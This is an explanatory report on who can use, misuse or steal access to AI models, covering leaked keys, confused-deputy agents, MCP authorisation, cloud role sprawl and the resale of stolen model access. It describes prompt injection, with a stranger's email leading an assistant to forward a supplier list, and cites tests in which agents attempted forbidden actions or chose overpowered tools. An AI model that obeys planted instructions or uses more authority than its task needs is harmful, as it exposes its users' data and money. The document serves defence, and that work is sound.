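LiteLLM now uses short-lived publishing credentials and a separate environment for each stage of a release. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. The retailer could do the same. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would also delay urgent security fixes, so somebody needs the authority to make exceptions.

### Free models behind public chatbots

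The retailer's chatbot answers questions about parcels, but the model behind it can also write code and translate contracts. The standing instructions discourage these uses, but no permission check blocks them. A visitor who asks for a Python program may well get one, as visitors to Chipotle's ordering chatbot did.

A retailer's chat window doesn't restrict access to the model much, because any other program can send text to the same address on the retailer's server. In effect, the retailer runs a free endpoint for a general-purpose model.

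The application's own code can restrict the chatbot to a narrower job. For example, it could cap each request at 2,000 input tokens, including the instructions, and each reply at 500 tokens, which is plenty for a question about a parcel. On Opus 5.5, the most expensive request would then cost 1.8 cents, compared with 70 cents for the rewritten paper. The caps would also make the chatbot a poor coding assistant, since programming tasks often need long inputs. They wouldn't limit the number of requests, however.

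The retailer could also add a filter that rejects questions unrelated to shopping. Filters let some unrelated questions through and block some legitimate ones, such as whether a laptop can run a certain Python program. A strict filter makes more sense for a pizza chain than for an electronics shop.

A flaw in an application can expose the model's standing instructions as well as computing time. Some applications assemble the model's entire input in the visitor's browser, where visitors can read and replace the instructions with the browser's own tools. Assembling the input on the server prevents this, but the model may still repeat its instructions to someone who asks. A retailer should therefore assume that customers can read the instructions, and keep passwords, supplier prices and unannounced discounts out of them.

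Order data needs a stricter barrier. If the application reads orders with a database login that has access to every customer's records, one programming mistake can show a customer someone else's order. A safer design has the database itself return only the signed-in customer's orders, so the same mistake returns no orders.

Phone apps can also expose keys, because every user has a copy of the program. Anyone can unpack an Android app with free tools and read any keys its developers left inside. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found 32 Google keys in 22 popular Android apps, which could give access to Google's Gemini models. The apps have more than 500 million users in total, but that figure reflects how widely the keys have spread, not how many people were harmed.

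A larger scan by the mobile security company Quokka covered 250,000 apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that 39.5% of the apps contained Google keys and that the scan found more than 35,000 different keys. Since 39.5% is almost 99,000 apps, many apps must share keys, and cancelling a shared key could break several apps at once. Quokka counted Google keys of all kinds, so the number that work for Gemini is probably smaller.

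An app should call its developer's own server, which holds the key and checks the user. But Google had told many of the developers who left its keys in public view that this was safe, so they were not being careless.

### Old keys that gained access to Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. The keys identified a project for billing, and Google instructed developers to paste them into public web pages. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains how that advice became dangerous. Its author, Leon, works at Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials.

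Suppose the retailer put a Maps key on its store-finder page in 2023, and in 2025 a developer switched on Gemini in the same Google project to try out an idea. From then on, the Maps key also worked for Gemini, even though neither the key nor the page had changed. Google sent no warning. Anyone who copied the key from the page could run the model at the retailer's expense, use up its quota and read files the developer had uploaded for the experiment.

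Leon's team searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team confirmed that it worked by using it to retrieve Gemini's list of available models. The archive does not contain every web page, so there were presumably more affected keys.

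The scan counted keys that people could misuse, but the evidence of actual misuse is more anecdotal. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays developers' reports, including one on Reddit of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. These reports show that bills can be very large, but not how often this happens.

In November 2025, Google told Truffle Security that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after Leon's team had shown it examples from Google's own websites. Gemini began to reject unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, according to Truffle Security, and Google planned to stop accepting its standard keys for Gemini by September. The replacement keys work only for Gemini by default. With this change, a Maps key can no longer give access to Gemini, but developers can still leak the new keys in the usual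 ways.

Cloud roles, which both people and programs can hold, can gain access in the same way. If an administrator gave a reporting script permission in 2022 to do anything in the retailer's cloud account, the script can also call any model the retailer adds later. Nobody decided to give the script access to a model, and a person reviewing the model's settings would not think to look for the script.

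Some tools create such broad roles automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an Amazon toolkit for deploying agents on Bedrock did this by default. It gave each agent a role with privileges across the whole account instead of just the resources the agent needed. Unit 42 named the problem "Agent God Mode". The default saves developers some work during setup, which is probably why few of them restrict the role later.

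Someone with permissions they shouldn't have may be able to do harm without calling a model. For instance, an employee who can read the folder where the retailer stores its Bedrock logs can read customers' conversations without access to any model. *We Found Eight Attack Vectors Inside* (2026), an article by the security company XM Cyber in The Hacker News, describes eight ways to attack a company's Bedrock set-up, including tampering with logs, compromising document collections and hijacking agents. Bedrock can also connect a model to customer records in Salesforce or files in SharePoint, so permissions over these connections matter as much as permission to send inputs. XM Cyber's list doesn't show how often these attacks happen.

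Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, recommend separate roles for deploying an AI application and running it. If one role did both, someone who took over the running chatbot could also rewrite it. The researchers also suggest explicit denials to protect the stored secrets that connect a model to outside data. On Amazon's cloud, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so it also blocks old, forgotten roles.

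The simplest precaution is to switch on a new model service in a new project or account that has no existing keys or roles. If the retailer's developer had tried out Gemini in a separate project, the Maps key would not have given access to it.

### How to find the indirect paths

A company can find many of these paths by making two lists. The first contains every identity that can call the model, configure it or pay for it, whether that identity is a person's login, a key, a role or a machine. The second contains every person or program that can act as each identity. This includes people who know the password, software on the same machine, and anyone who can read the stored key, reset the login or give themselves permission to act as the identity.

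The retailer's lists might look like this.

| Identity | What it can do | Who can act as it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's gateway | Call Haiku 5.5 | People who can log in to its machine, software installed there, and visitors through the chatbot |
| Test key | Call Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Five developers, and the contractor who finished in spring |
| Release system | Configure the chatbot | Anyone who can approve a code change, and every tool that runs during a release |
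| Cloud administrator | Call, configure and pay | Two administrators, and the help desk that resets their passwords |
| Store-finder key | Call Gemini | Anyone who opens the web page, until the retailer or Google blocks the key |

Someone else may be able to act as any entry in the last column, so the retailer has to repeat the exercise for each new name until it finds no more. For example, if an outside firm runs the help desk with 30 employees, any of them can reset an administrator's password and take control of everything in the table. The retailer would not find these employees by reading its list of keys. It could prevent such a takeover by requiring the other administrator to approve each reset.

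The retailer should then remove any access that has no current purpose, such as the contractor's, narrow what remains, and check the result against its logs. If an identity called the model last month but is missing from the first list, the list is incomplete. If a listed identity has not called the model for six months, the retailer can probably remove its access, after checking that no yearly job needs it.

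Leon advises Google's customers to find every project in which someone has switched on Gemini, then find every key in those projects that can call it, and then check whether any of those keys are public. Leon recommends starting with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those under Google's earlier advice.

The lists go out of date whenever the retailer switches on a service, hires a supplier or installs new software on the gateway. They also include only what the company can see. Anthropic could have listed its evaluation contractor, but only the contractor knew which workers held logins, and even it may not have known who else was using them. A provider can reduce this gap by issuing a separate credential to each of the contractor's workers, so that their names appear on its own list.

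## What happens when an agent acts on someone's behalf?

If an agent can act as an identity, it is hard to list everyone else who can, because anyone who writes text that the agent reads may be able to influence what it does. Suppose the retailer gives its staff an assistant that can search company files, read and send email, and issue refunds. A stranger with no account at the retailer can email an employee, and the assistant may read that email.

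Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority for them. The problem is older than language models, and the original case is still one of the clearest.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

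One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names. This would not have worked well, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy thought the real fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and "no way to keep them apart".

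Tymshare then let programs state which of two authorities they were using. A request to write to the billing file on the user's authority would now fail, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and nobody can give a capability they don't have.

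### A stranger's email

An employee in the retailer's accounts department asks the assistant to summarise this week's invoices. One email in the inbox from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the supplier list to an outside address. Like the chatbot that read a planted sentence in a product sheet, the assistant may follow this instruction as if the employee had written it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

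If the model follows the instruction, the assistant calls the email service with a valid credential. The service authenticates the assistant, confirms that it may send email for this employee, and sends the list. The stranger has gained indirect access to the model, the files and the email service without logging in to any of them.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in which an agent reading invoices passes a planted request to a second agent that handles payments. They point out that Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, while an agent's response to the same text can vary. So if a company tests an assistant with a malicious email and it behaves well, the company can't assume it will do so next time.

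The two cases also differ in who lacks permission. Tymshare's user was not allowed to change the billing file, so checking the user's permissions would have prevented the damage. The accounts employee is allowed to see the supplier list and send email, so the same check would let the stranger's request through.

In tests, agents fairly often attempt forbidden actions when planted instructions call for them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the planted instructions looked like a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The test prevented the actions from taking effect, so these figures measure attempts, not successful attacks. They still matter to a company choosing a cheap model for a heavily used assistant.

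### Whose permissions should a search use?

Suppose the retailer has 10,000 files. The assistant's own account can read 9,500 of them, because it has to serve every department. A store manager can read 650, including 50 medical notes about the store's staff that the retailer withholds from the assistant. The manager asks the assistant what other managers earn.

| Permissions checked | Files the search can return | Result |
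|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 9,500 | The manager sees everyone's salary |
| The manager's | 650 | The salaries stay private, but planted instructions could reach the medical notes |
| The overlap of the two | 600 | Neither the salaries nor the medical notes can reach the model |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same salary question to define a confused deputy, an agent that reads a database for a user when the agent has permission to read it but the user does not. Checking only the agent's permissions can lead to this mistake, which is easy to make because the simplest way to set up a company-wide search is with a single powerful account.

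The overlap is the best default, but it stops the assistant from helping the manager with the medical notes, even though the manager is allowed to read them. A planted instruction could also still get the assistant to misuse any of the 600 files in the overlap. The retailer can reduce that number by also limiting access to the files relevant to the task. If the manager has asked about delivery complaints and 40 files concern them, the assistant needs access to only those 40.

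As with customers' orders, the database should enforce these limits. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect document retrieval, cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which moving the check into the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The test alone is modest evidence because the starting rate was so low. A better reason is that the database applies the same rule every time, whatever the user writes or a document contains.

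The rule works only if the files have correct labels. Leaks return when software has to guess permissions from the wording of a document or question. One type of confidentiality filter in the survey caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

If a company trains a model on its files instead of searching them for each question, it can't withhold individual files from the person asking. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that people may use such a model only if they may see all of its training data. Under that rule, almost nobody at the retailer could use a model trained on every file. A similar rule makes sense in a group chat, where the search should return only files that everyone in the chat may read.

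An agent with correct permissions can still reveal too much, because it can combine sources quickly. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a relationship from someone's calendar, location and email, although no single source discloses it.

### How to hand over authority

The manager now asks the assistant to summarise March's complaints about late parcels and to refund one customer's $5 delivery charge. The assistant has a search agent read the complaints and a refund agent pay the customer.

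1. The manager signs in, and the assistant proves its own identity separately.
2. An authorisation server issues the assistant an access token that names both of them and lists what the task allows.
3. Before each hand-over, the assistant obtains a narrower access token for the agent that will do the work.
4. The file store and the payment service each check the manager's permissions, the agent's permissions and the limits in the access token. They record the decision.
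5. When the task ends, the remaining access tokens stop working.

| Who | What they can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read 650 files, refund up to $200 per order | Until the manager changes jobs |
| Assistant | Read 40 complaints, refund up to $5 on one order | Until the task ends |
| Search agent | Read the same 40 complaints | Ten minutes |
| Refund agent | Refund up to $5 on one order | One use |

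If someone plants a demand for a refund in a complaint, the search agent may try to obey it, but the payment service will reject the request because the agent's access token only allows reading.

The access token needs to name both the assistant and the manager it is acting for. If it named only the assistant, the payment service couldn't distinguish a manager's request from a cashier's. If it named only the manager, the log would attribute the assistant's actions to the manager, and the retailer couldn't cut off the assistant without locking out the manager too. OWASP says that for agents "it matters who acted under whose authority", and recommends recording each action, its target and whether the policy allowed it, in a log that the agent cannot change.

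OAuth has an extension for exchanging one access token for another when a program acts for a person. Macaroons, another design, let the holder of a credential add restrictions that later holders can't remove, so an agent could narrow the authority it passes on at each hand-over. Surapani and colleagues describe the agent-specific versions of such credentials as early proposals that depend on tool providers adopting them.

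Turning the manager's request into exact limits is harder than issuing the access token. A typical OAuth permission lets a program read files but doesn't specify which task it is for, who may receive the results or when the task is finished. A person who writes "sort out these complaints" hasn't specified any of this either. If a model sets the limits after reading the complaints, text planted in them could lead it to set wider limits.

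### Why one agent shouldn't trust another automatically

Suppose a cashier who isn't allowed to approve refunds asks a support agent for a $500 refund. The support agent passes the request to a finance agent, which checks that it came from the real support agent, then pays the refund. Each login was genuine, but nobody with the authority to approve the refund had approved it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that language models are especially prone to this failure because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes using cryptographic proof to trace every agent's authority back to a grant from a person. The payment service would then check for a manager's approval, find only the cashier's request, and refuse it.

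Permissions can also change while agents are working. If the retailer dismisses the manager halfway through a long task, a permission check at the start would not stop the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing a permission interrupt them. It also warns of agents that keep running after their supervising agent has been shut down. OWASP advises that operators be able to stop an agent by cancelling its credentials or isolating it, without relying on the agent to cooperate.

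Restricting where an agent may send data can keep the data from unapproved destinations. But *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves mathematically that if an agent may write to an outside destination, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. For example, a retailer's assistant with permission to email one supplier could include a rival supplier's prices in the message. The retailer would have to check the email's contents as well as its recipient.

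Many agents lack even a check on the details of each action. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none checks whether the values in a request, such as the account that will receive a payment, are allowed. Developers can add this check themselves, but they have to know it is missing.

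Mellafe Zuvic also built a program that checks each request against a list of approved accounts and a maximum amount. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 more by a model that learned from earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless requests. These tests were small and run by the program's developer, but the principle is sound as long as people write the list and the model can't alter it.

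### The rules for connecting agents to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An agent's software connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message.

*Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), makes authorisation optional. Servers that use it over the web should follow a set procedure. When the agent's software makes a request, the server refuses it and specifies the permissions required. The user signs in and approves them, and an authorisation server issues an access token for that MCP server only. The MCP server must reject any token meant for another service.

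The server also mustn't pass on the agent's access token. If the retailer's MCP server needs to call the order system, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token. Otherwise, the order system could log the wrong caller, and a thief could use one stolen token at several services.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a confused deputy can arise when a user approves access. Some MCP servers use the same identity with an outside service for every agent. Once a user approves access, the outside service may remember the approval and not ask again, even if the next request comes from an attacker's program. The MCP server must therefore ask the user separately about each program that requests access.

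If an agent needs another permission partway through a task, it can request a new access token. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July version of MCP has agents' software keep the earlier permissions when it requests the new token, which suits long tasks that move between systems. But this means the agent's authority grows as it works, whereas least privilege would require it to drop permissions it no longer needs. A company that follows the July version should at least end all of these permissions when the task ends.

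Many servers don't use these protections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% offered their tools without any login, 29% used fixed keys and 30% used OAuth.

The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 41% figure is therefore better evidence of how common open servers are than of how much data they expose.

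Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one. They had to leave out many others, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the 119 may be less secure than average.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, so the share open to anyone may be lower. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% lacked OAuth but only 41% had no login.

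### The AgentCore flaws

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents. It can run an agent's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The code may need extra software packages, so Amazon's developer kit includes a function that takes a package's name and builds the command to install it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that the security company BeyondTrust found a way to hide a command inside a package name. The sandbox then ran the command. This resembles the Tymshare case, where a program also accepted a name from someone else and acted on it with its own authority.

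The public record of the flaw dates from 17 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tightened the rules for package names to fix it, but BeyondTrust got around the new rules too. AWS announced the second flaw on 23 July in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) and fixed it in version 1.18.1 of the kit. BeyondTrust published its full account on 28 September.

The sandbox's isolation held throughout, but BeyondTrust's researchers could read temporary credentials inside it. These credentials belonged to the role that Amazon's cloud had assigned to the sandbox. An attacker who had them could do whatever the role allowed, and the activity could look normal in the logs. The attacker could reach much more through a role with account-wide privileges, like those that Unit 42 found in the defaults of an Amazon toolkit, than through a role that could read only one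 folder.

Credentials were at risk only if the company used a vulnerable version, had attached a role to the sandbox and let an outsider influence the package name. AWS's notice describes the attacker as an authenticated user, but BeyondTrust pointed out that the name could also come from untrusted content that an agent had processed, which would let a stranger attack through the agent without logging in. AWS tells customers to update the kit and not to pass model-generated names to the function. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need one.

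### What narrow permissions cost

"Identity & Privilege Abuse" is the third entry in OWASP's (2025) list of the ten main security risks for agents. The remedies summarised by the security company Aikido include short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a separate identity for each agent and a check on every action. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that an agent should have access for its current task and "ideally not one second longer". Cloudflare has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security services, but independent evidence also supports it.

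*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool than they need. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which summarises the results, six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Agents chose powerful tools more often after a weaker one had failed. The study measured choices rather than harm, and newer models may choose better. Even so, a company shouldn't give an agent a tool that can delete files and rely on the agent to choose a read-only tool instead.

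Extra privileges are also common in skills, which are ready-made packages that give agents new abilities. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, about 10%, did more than their tasks required.

Narrow permissions are difficult mainly because nobody knows in advance everything a general-purpose agent will need. An agent investigating a late parcel may discover halfway through that it needs the courier's records. If it has to ask for permission, a two-minute job can be held up until a manager is available to approve the request. An access token that expires before the job is finished causes the same delay.

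Asking a person to approve each step also uses up their attention. If an agent asks a manager for approval 40 times during a task and each request takes 15 seconds, the manager spends ten minutes on approvals and is probably granting them without reading by the end. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to grant broad, lasting approval. They don't measure how quickly this happens, but the risk is plausible to anyone who has clicked through a series of cookie notices.

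They suggest matching the check to the possible harm. An agent could read low-risk files without interruption, using a narrow access token, while software checks medium-risk actions automatically. A person would approve payments, deletions, outside messages and changes to permissions. The retailer could relax this by letting software approve refunds under $20 to the customer's original card, where a mistake would lose little money. It would still need a cap on total refunds, since an agent can make many small mistakes quickly.

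If an older service accepts only fixed keys, the retailer can put a small program in front of it that holds the key, accepts short-lived access tokens from agents and checks each request, so the agents never see the key. However, the program has more authority than any of the agents that call it, so it can become a confused deputy too if it doesn't check whom each request is for. The retailer also has to block every other route to the service, or someone with the key could bypass the program.

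## How is model access stolen or left open, and what does it cost?

Someone with a stolen key that works can call the model directly, without having to mislead an agent. The provider treats the thief's requests as the account owner's and bills the owner for them. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, from "LLM" (large language model) and "hijacking". In 2024, the known cases involved a few intruders in other people's cloud accounts. By 2026, resellers were selling stolen access on monthly plans and notifying customers of outages.

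People can use some models without stealing access, because the owners run them on their own machines with software that doesn't require a login and leave those machines reachable from the internet.

### The first reported cases

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published on 6 May 2024, gave the first public account of intruders using stolen cloud credentials to reach rented language models. Sysdig, the security company where Brucato works, had observed the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials*, the intruders got the credentials through a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building web applications. The flaw had been public since 2021, so a routine update would have blocked this route. The sequence is common enough that AWS's guide for investigators includes a similar example, where a flaw in a web application leads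 to stolen credentials and then to unauthorised use of Bedrock in several regions.

The intruders in the 2024 case wanted Anthropic's Claude models. Sysdig found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from many people and forwards them from one place, which suggested that the intruders meant to sell access. It estimated that this kind of use could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody noticed, though no victim had reported such a bill.

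Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) followed the activity through that summer and reported more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by attackers, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July. It also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July, but those two bursts made up about 89% of the total, so the rise is weak evidence of a steady trend. The 11 July burst, at nearly six requests a second, shows how fast one set of stolen credentials can be used.

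Sysdig also raised its estimate of the possible cost to a victim to over $100,000 a day, because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus could cost two to three times as much as Claude 2. Two years later, companies were receiving bills of that size.

### Where the credentials come from

An API key is a short piece of text, so it can leak from anywhere a program or person stores text. Phone apps, web pages and a compromised version of the LiteLLM gateway have leaked keys. The 2026 investigations found several more sources.

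Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published the most detailed investigation, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), on 2 November. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant handled that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that the intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a key belonging to a program, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, or a login session that was still active. They less often started with a key made specifically for a language model.

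A cloud credential can do more than a model key. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), intruders in several of Mandiant's cases switched on a language model service that the victim had never enabled. Suppose the retailer keeps its warehouse records in a separate cloud account and has never used AI there. If an administrator's login for that account leaks, the retailer can still receive a large bill for AI. Sysdig saw attackers enabling models in 2024 and warned then that leaving a model disabled is no protection.

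A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got into a cloud machine through a badly configured key. It also ran a web page that looked like a portal for joining a group of language model users and asked visitors to paste in data that contained an active access token. Multifactor authentication did not protect these visitors, because a service issues the token after the user has passed the authentication checks.

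Malicious software packages can collect credentials from many companies at once. Unit 42 describes packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, that copy a developer's credentials and then infect any packages the developer publishes. Unit 42 thinks the credentials stolen in two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers for years. This depends on how many victims replace their keys, and Unit 42 gives no figure for that.

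Deleting a key from a file often leaves it exposed. Programmers keep their code in systems that store every earlier version, so anyone who can read the history may still find a key deleted last year. The owner has to cancel the key as well as delete it.

Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google's report lists a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that attackers used to turn an ordinary key, issued to one application, into an administrator's key. A company that had given each application its own limited key would have lost that protection until it installed the fix.

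### Eight minutes to administrator

A leaked credential with modest permissions can lead to full control of an account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs a break-in that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The victim kept working credentials in publicly readable storage on Amazon's cloud, alongside documents for an AI system to search.

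The credentials belonged to an identity that the victim had probably created to automate tasks on Bedrock. It had only limited access to Bedrock, but it could edit the code of small programs in the account, one of which ran with administrator rights. The intruder edited that program to issue a new key for an administrator. The program had become a kind of confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. The intruder had the administrator key eight minutes after the credentials were stolen.

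The intruder then used 19 identities in the account, so the activity was harder to trace and cancelling one key would not have ended it. After checking that Bedrock was not recording the content of requests, the intruder called nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The intruder also rented a machine with eight graphics processors for $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, which cost the victim less than $3. Sysdig does not say how much the model use cost, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an intruder can move than of the cost of the intrusion.

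Sysdig believes that the intruder had help from a language model. One script tried to download code from an Anthropic page that has never existed, and the intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were the digits in ascending or descending order. Language models often invent plausible details of this kind. These mistakes are more convincing evidence than the intruder's speed, since a person with a prepared script can also be fast.

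The retailer could have found the same weakness by listing who can act as each identity. Anyone who can edit a program can use all of that program's permissions, so the automated Bedrock identity belonged on the list of those who could act as an administrator. Sysdig recommends allowing each identity to change only the programs it needs to change. It also suggests a policy, set above the individual account, that limits which models anyone in the account can call, including an intruder with administrator rights there.

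### How transfer stations resell access

A single stolen key is an unreliable product because its rightful owner may cancel it soon after the sale. Resellers therefore pool many keys or accounts behind a proxy. Unit 42 calls such a service a "transfer station", and Google calls it an "LLM Mixer".

The customer buys credit and receives a key issued by the transfer station. When the customer sends a question, the transfer station checks the customer's balance, picks a real credential from its pool, forwards the question to the provider and returns the answer. If the provider rejects the credential, the transfer station can use another. The transfer station never shows the customer the stolen credential or tells the provider who the customer is.

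The retailer's gateway does nearly the same job for the retailer's own applications. Many transfer stations run on new-api or one-api, two open-source programs that anyone can install to perform these functions. The software alone is therefore not evidence of theft, which depends on where the keys came from.

According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), Google found a "division of labor" in which some groups break into companies and others sell the access. An attacker who is good at stealing cloud credentials no longer needs to find customers. In one of Google's cases, the attacker registered a web address that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the victim's access to a reseller called newapi.pro, whose paying customers then used up the victim's quotas.

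Some intruders try to stay under rate limits. Sugue describes a method that Google calls "burn and rotate", in which an attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts for programs inside the victim's cloud account. A rate limit on each account would not have limited the attacker's total use. The attacker also monitored the victim's billing page to see how much the activity was costing.

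Jet Night, one of the services Google examined, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes from this gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. That is plausible, but the price alone does not prove it, since a reseller might also split one legitimate subscription among several customers. Jet Night's own notices are better evidence. Markovic reports that the service announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

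Unit 42 is more cautious about transfer stations in general. It describes a grey market, much of it advertised in Chinese on shopping sites such as Taobao, in which "many operators" use stolen credentials. Some stations may therefore have paid for all their access, in breach of a provider's terms but without leaving a victim with the bill.

### Who buys stolen access?

Most customers seem to want the models for ordinary uses at a lower price. Unit 42 says many are software developers looking for cheap access. Others live in places where the providers do not offer their models. Unit 42 adds that governments could use transfer stations to train their own models on the answers of better ones, but it describes no case of this.

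In 2024, Sysdig read the prompts that attackers had sent through compromised accounts, and this is still the best evidence of what people did with stolen access. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character, and much of it was sexual. English made up 80% of the prompts and Korean 10%. One user was a student at a Russian university who needed help with a final project on chatbots, when American technology companies had restricted their services in Russia.

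Sysdig could read the prompts only where the victim's account had logging turned on. Some attackers check for logging and avoid accounts that have it on, and others turn it off. The sample therefore leaves out the more careful thieves, who may have had more harmful purposes. It also predates the coding agents that now use a large share of the tokens providers sell, so role-play is probably a smaller part of the trade today.

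Microsoft's lawsuit over a network it calls Storm-2139 concerns a more harmful use. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to reach Microsoft's AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold that access to others with instructions. Users then made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

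These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, but the company had to present them to a judge, which security companies don't have to do before publishing a blog post. The case also shows why a spending cap is an incomplete remedy, since an image costs only a few cents to generate and the person in it is harmed regardless of the cost.

Customers of a transfer station take risks too. Unit 42 warns that the operator may send a question to a weaker model than the one advertised, which most customers would find hard to detect. The operator can also read everything that passes through. A developer who uses one to work on a company's code may expose passwords in that code, which could then be stolen.

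### A million-dollar bill in eight hours

In the largest case in Google's report, someone supplied Jet Night with stolen keys. According to Markovic, the case involved more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and cost the victim nearly a million dollars.

Over the eight hours, the calls averaged more than 17 a second and just under $2 each. By comparison, having Claude Fable 5.2 rewrite a 125,000-token research paper costs $1.40. Google does not name the models, but the average call must have been either very long or sent to a very expensive model. Coding agents could explain this, because an agent typically sends the model a long record of its work at every step. Half a million short questions about parcels would have cost the victim about $4,000 on Opus 5.5.

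Unit 42 says that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day, leading to hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. Thirty million calls for $300,000, for example, would average one cent each, about a two-hundredth of the average in Google's case. A company that monitored only the number of calls could miss a smaller number of expensive calls like those in Google's case.

In other cases, the charges built up more slowly. Duggan, whose small company tracks such thefts, mentions one in which someone used a key stolen from a non-profit that evaluates AI to run about $600,000 of inference over three weeks.

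| Case | Duration | Cost to the victim | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation non-profit | Three weeks | About $600,000 | About $1,200 |
| Google's one-day cases | One day | Over $100,000 | Over $4,100 |
| Jet Night's supplier | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000 |

The thief who used the retailer's key to rewrite one research paper a minute on Opus 5.5 was spending $42 an hour. Jet Night's supplier spent money about 3,000 times as fast. At that rate, a thief could spend $125,000 before a one-hour access token expired, so a short token lifetime is not enough protection without a spending cap.

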